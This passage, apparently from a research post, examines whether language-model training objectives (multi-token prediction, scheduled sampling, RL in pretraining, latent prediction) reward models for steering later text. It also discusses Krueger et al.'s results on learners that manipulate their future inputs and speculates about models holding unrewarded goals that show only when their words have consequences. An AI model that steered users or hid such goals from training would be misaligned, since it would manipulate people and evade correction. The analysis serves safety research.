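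Training puts no such pressure on the first head, because the second head continues from the true value of $z_1$, not from the first head's prediction. Suppose that $z_2$ is always 0 when $z_1$ is 0, but depends on $x$ in some complicated way when $z_1$ is 1. If the second head continued from the first head's prediction, predicting 0 more often for $z_1$ would make $z_2$ easier to predict. Since it continues from the true value, doing so would only increase the first head's error.

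Oesterheld also considers whether the first head might pass on useful information. Let $z_1$ be the $x$-th Fibonacci number and $z_2$ the one after it. For $x=10$, these are 55 and 89. The first head can calculate Fibonacci numbers, but the second is too small to. The first head could help by encoding the previous number, 34, in distant decimal places and answering 55.0000000000034, so that the second head would only have to add 34 and 55. Training on the true $z_1$ won't teach the first head to do this, because the second head never receives those decimals.

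If the second head did receive the first head's prediction, training would still not push the first head's own parameters to make that prediction useful to the second head, since only the error on $z_1$ trains them. But it would push the shared module $f$ to do so, because the error on $z_2$ would now depend partly on the first head's prediction, unless the developers blocked gradients through that prediction. This matters for language models because most of their parameters are usually in the shared trunk.

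### A worked example

The difference is measurable in an invented language where every text has two tokens. In 60 per cent of texts, the first token is A and the second is C or D with equal probability. In the other 40 per cent, the first token is B and the second is always E.

Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to A as the first token. The expected next-token loss on that token is

$$-0.6\ln p-0.4\ln(1-p),$$

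which is smallest at $p=0.60$. The loss on the second token doesn't depend on $p$, because the model sees the true first token before predicting it.

Two-token training adds a head that predicts the second token before the first is known. Its best prediction is 0.3 for C, 0.3 for D and 0.4 for E, with an expected loss of about 1.09 nats. This loss again doesn't depend on $p$, so the optimal $p$ stays at 0.60 whatever weight the loss gets.

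Now suppose that the model also writes a first token itself, and the text continues from that token by the rules of the language. After A, the model can do no better than a coin toss between C and D, which costs $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. After B, it predicts E with certainty and pays nothing. The model writes A with probability $p$, so the expected loss on its own text is $p\ln 2$, and the total becomes

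$$-0.6\ln p-0.4\ln(1-p)+p\ln 2.$$

The minimum satisfies $0.6/p-0.4/(1-p)=\ln 2$, which gives $p \approx 0.43$. The model now writes A much less often than it appears in the real texts, only because A leads to text that is harder to predict. If A led to five coin tosses, the optimum would fall to about 0.15.

This shift occurs only if training accounts for how $p$ affects the last term. If training treated the model's own token as given and only improved the next prediction, the optimal $p$ would return to 0.60.

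### Learning from its own mistakes

Language models have to continue from their own output when they generate text, so researchers were training models on their own output long before current language models. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) always trained the network to predict the true token, but gave it either the true previous token or one it had generated, chosen at random before each prediction. The share of generated tokens grew as training went on.

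In image captioning, scheduled sampling raised BLEU-4, a measure of overlap with human-written captions, from 28.8 to 30.6. When the network received only its own tokens throughout training, the score fell to 11.2.

Here a different output changes a later input, but Bengio and colleagues didn't pass gradients back through the choice of token, and left that for future work. The network therefore learned to recover from its earlier mistakes, but training didn't penalize those mistakes for the later errors they caused.

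Scheduled sampling can train a model to write the wrong word. In an example from *Differentiable Scheduled Sampling for Credit Assignment* (2017), the reference sentence is "The cat purrs" and the model writes "The dog barks", so scheduled sampling trains the model to write "purrs" after "dog". The paper replaces the hard choice of one token with a smooth approximation, so that the error on "purrs" can also correct the choice of "dog".

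That correction does reward the model for the effect of its words, but only in a limited way, because the target is still "purrs" whatever the model writes. The model can benefit from choosing words that help it guess a fixed continuation, much like the hidden decimals in Oesterheld's example, but it can't make the task easier by moving the text to a simpler subject.

*How (not) to Train your Generative Model* (Huszár, 2015) proves for two-token sequences that scheduled sampling also has the wrong optimum. In the invented language, suppose that half of the first tokens in the input are the model's own. Sometimes the real text is B E but the model has written A, so it has to predict E after A. Its best prediction after A is then 0.4 for C, 0.4 for D and 0.2 for E, even though E never follows A in the real texts. When all the first tokens are the model's own, the best prediction ignores the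 first token completely. Huszár suggests that scheduled sampling may have worked partly because researchers stopped training before the model reached this optimum.

### Scoring a finished text

Scoring the whole text removes the fixed target, so the model can also benefit from influencing what comes later in the text. *Curriculum-Based Neighborhood Sampling For Sequence Prediction* (2018) describes an early method of this kind, MIXER, which starts with ordinary training and gradually switches to the model's own tokens. A task-specific score then measures whether those tokens led to a good result.

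MIXER updates the model with a standard rule called REINFORCE. For a text $y$ that the model wrote and a score $R(y)$, the rule is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}[R(y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\Big[R(y)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})\Big].$$

The same final score multiplies every token's term, so training makes an opening word more likely when texts that begin with it tend to score well, even if the word is an unlikely way to start.

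The loss formula alone doesn't always show whether training rewards a model for influencing later text. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes STaR, in which a model writes answers, a program discards the ones that get a reward of 0, and training continues on the rest with the ordinary next-token loss.

Suppose a checker for the invented language accepts A C and B E but rejects A D. Of 100 texts from a well-trained model, about 60 start with A and 40 with B. The checker keeps about 30 of those that start with A and all of those that start with B. Next-token training on the remaining 70 texts gives A a probability of 30/70, or 0.43, which happens to be close to the optimum in the earlier example. The loss is the same as in pretraining, but the model generated the texts and the checker filtered them by their endings.

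### Reinforcement learning during pretraining

Developers usually add reinforcement learning after pretraining, but since 2025 several groups have moved it earlier. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), the model reads part of a document, writes out its reasoning, and predicts the next token. It gets a reward if that token matches the document. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) uses a similar method, but the model predicts the next segment of text.

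Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, use a more gradual reward. For a written thought $c$ and the document's next token $x_t$, it is

$$\text{reward}(c)=\ln\frac{p_\theta(x_t\mid c,\,x_{<t})}{\bar p(x_t\mid x_{<t})},$$

where $\bar p$ is the prediction of a slowly updated copy of the model that doesn't see the thought. If the thought raises the probability of the true token from 0.2 to 0.6, the reward is $\ln 3$, or about 1.10. Training treats this reward as a constant and only changes how likely the model is to write such thoughts.

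These methods reward a model for influencing text that it will read, because a different thought would change a later prediction and its score. But the only text the model can influence is its own thoughts. The next token in the document stays the same whatever the model thinks, and in RLP each reward covers just one token of the document. The model learns to write thoughts that help it predict, and it has no reason to prefer an easier document.

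Hatamizadeh and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, where it raised the average benchmark score from 30.3 to 36.0. Further next-token training on the same tokens raised it to 30.9. Most of the method's advantage came from science and general-knowledge questions, and on mathematics the advantage was only about one point.

*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) goes further by scoring text that the model writes in place of the document. The method splits documents into 128-token pieces. For each piece, a stronger model compares the original text, its own rewrite, and several continuations by the model in training. In one version of the method, training then makes the highest-scoring candidate more likely and the lowest-scoring one less likely.

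Early in training, the model's own continuations are poor, so it mostly learns from the other two candidates, which its output doesn't affect. As its continuations start to win, it gets more credit for where its own text leads. This credit covers at most 128 tokens, because the next piece starts from the real document.

The judge's preferences therefore matter. Tan and colleagues found that their first judge favoured continuations that felt complete over those that fitted the context better. Training with that judge would have rewarded a model for steering every passage towards a quick ending. To correct this bias, they trained the judge and instructed it to ignore whether a continuation feels unfinished.

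In the paper's own evaluations, a 1.4-billion-parameter Llama 2 model whose pretraining was continued with this method won up to 86.3 per cent of quality comparisons against ordinary pretraining. Methods like this blur the line between pretraining and reinforcement learning, so we can no longer safely assume that a model's pretraining did not reward it for the effects of its words.

### Diffusion drafts

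A diffusion model's own drafts can enter training in two ways. In the first, the model fills in some of the blanks and is then trained to recover the original text from the result. This is the diffusion version of scheduled sampling. The draft changes a later input but not the target, and training doesn't reward the model's earlier choices for their effect on later predictions unless the training signal can pass back through the draft.

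In the second case, training scores the finished draft. Ni and colleagues trained LLaDA this way with reinforcement learning, and Google used reinforcement learning in the second stage of DiffusionGemma's training. A choice made early in the order of writing then gets credit for what it leads to. If a model writes the last sentence of an argument first, that choice would get credit for how well the model then wrote the sentences before it.

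### Predicting its own hidden states

*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* and LightMTP, the method of Czinczoll and colleagues, both train a model to predict its own later hidden states. The model computes those states by reading the true text, so they would be the same even if it had predicted a different word.

But the trunk computes both the state that the prediction starts from and the target state, so it could reduce the loss by making the target easier to predict. In the extreme case, called representational collapse, it would produce the same hidden state at every position. That state would be perfectly predictable but would carry no information about the text.

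The next-token loss prevents complete collapse, because identical states would give the same next-token probabilities everywhere. It does less to prevent partial collapse, in which the states become more alike in ways that hardly affect the next-token probabilities.

The usual remedy is to block the gradient from reaching the target, so that the update moves only the prediction. Without the block, if the prediction is 2 and the target is 5, training could reduce the error by moving both numbers towards 3.5. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* reports better results with the block, even though the next-token loss already gives some protection.

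*Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), which uses the one-step version of the same method, blocks the target for the same reason. Both papers also freeze the output head in the part of the loss that compares next-token probabilities. Otherwise the head could reduce the loss by assigning similar probabilities to different states.

The target still changes when the correction is blocked, because each update to the trunk also changes the states it will compute next time. Czinczoll and colleagues therefore also tried a safeguard, the variance penalty, which makes hidden states less alike. It scales every hidden state in a text to length 1, averages them, and penalises the length of the average. That length is 1 if all the states point in the same direction, 0.71 if they are evenly divided between two perpendicular directions, and 0 if they are evenly divided between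 two opposite directions.

Even without these safeguards, the trunk would make its internal states more predictable, not the text it writes. This collapse would make the model less capable, but the objective would still not reward it for steering a reader or a conversation.

### Text written by earlier models

A pretraining corpus doesn't change during a training run, but it may contain text that earlier models wrote. Suppose a model often ends emails with a certain phrase, people post those emails online, and a later model trains on them. The first model's output has then changed the later model's training targets, but the first model wasn't rewarded for this because its training was already over.

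janus argues that the assumption of consequence-blindness partly breaks down when a model trains on text that it or similar models wrote. When the author is a person, the model has a fixed target to learn. When the author is nearly a copy of the model, a habit that both share will make the prediction come true, and it becomes unclear what the model should predict. janus says that the effects on training are unknown, both in theory and in practice.

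Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied a general version of this problem, in which a learning system changes the data it will later receive. They call an incentive present if a behaviour would improve the system's performance. The incentive is revealed if the system would learn that behaviour given enough capacity and training, and hidden if it wouldn't. Scheduled sampling fits the definition of a hidden incentive well, because the model could reduce later errors by choosing different tokens, but training doesn't teach it to do so.

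To test when hidden incentives become apparent, Krueger and colleagues asked a simple learner to predict two random numbers that each average zero. The best guess for both is zero. But if the learner guessed above 0.5 for one of them, the other would be exactly zero in the next round. Guessing just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the average squared error for that number now, but makes the next round easier.

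Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent did not exploit this opportunity. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20 per cent with copies of the best. With large populations, the learners often began to make the manipulative guess. Their individual training was as short-sighted as before, but the outer loop compared results after the guesses had taken effect, so it favoured learners that had made their own later tasks easier.

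An outer loop isn't always necessary. In a second test, a learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating loses it half a point now and gains it a full point in the next round, so a learner trained only on immediate reward should never cooperate. Yet with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, three of five such learners cooperated about 80 to 90 per cent of the time. A learner that cooperates has usually cooperated in the previous round too, so the point from that round tends to arrive as it cooperates again, and Q-learning wrongly credits the point to the current move.

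This second result is more worrying for training on model-written text, because that text also reflects the model's own habits. But the learner in the experiment had only two actions and saw their effects immediately. In pretraining, a model's words would enter only a later model's training data, mixed with a lot of other text, so any similar effect would probably be much weaker.

Language-model development has outer loops, in which developers try many training recipes and keep the ones whose models do best, often on tests of generated text. This could favour a recipe that produces models that steer later text, even if nothing within each training run rewards steering. The selection pressure is probably weak, since developers choose among relatively few recipes rather than directly copying the parameters of the best learners, as population-based training does.

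Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping, which repeatedly moves learners between copies of the environment so that another learner benefits from any manipulation. It reduced manipulation to nearly normal levels in most of the simple tests but didn't work in a simulation of news recommendation.

### Goals that training did not reward

The test concerns what training rewards, but a trained model may still have goals that training didn't reward. janus raises this objection, and Oesterheld adds the same caveat to his toy model. A network that has learned to predict how people pursue their aims has also learned much of what it would need to pursue aims itself, and some researchers think it might start to pursue its own.

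Training on fixed text works against such goals when they distort the model's predictions. If a model gave A a probability of 0.43 in the invented language because it preferred easy continuations, its average loss on the first token would be about 0.06 nats too high, and training would correct the error. But if a goal affected the model's output only when the model's words had consequences, it would not raise the training loss, so minimizing that loss would not tend to remove it.

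Such a model would have to recognise when it is writing and when it is only predicting a document. janus reports that larger models often do, because the text they generate gradually diverges from human writing. One commenter was sceptical and asked for examples, while another said they had seen the same thing but couldn't share the outputs. This is weak evidence, but the ability is plausible because the text in the context differs between the two situations.

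Better lookahead could help a model pursue such a goal, though it wouldn't create one. To steer a conversation towards a certain ending, a model has to anticipate which opening will lead there. In a loosely parallel result from Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, the outer loop increased the changes in users' interests and in the mix of users only among recommenders with an accuracy above 60 per cent. Below that level, it reduced them. A system may need to predict its users fairly well before it can benefit from changing them.

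The same argument applies to anything that makes a model more capable, including more data or a larger network. It counts against multi-token and related objectives only to the extent that they add lookahead that next-token training wouldn't have produced. None of the experiments comparing these objectives tested the models for such goals.

Reinforcement learning after pretraining is probably a more direct way for a model that looks ahead to learn to influence later text. It rewards the model for how its text turns out, but it can reinforce a good opening only if the model sometimes writes one. A model that already represents where a text is heading may write such openings more often, so it could learn to influence later text in fewer attempts, even though pretraining never rewarded it for doing so.
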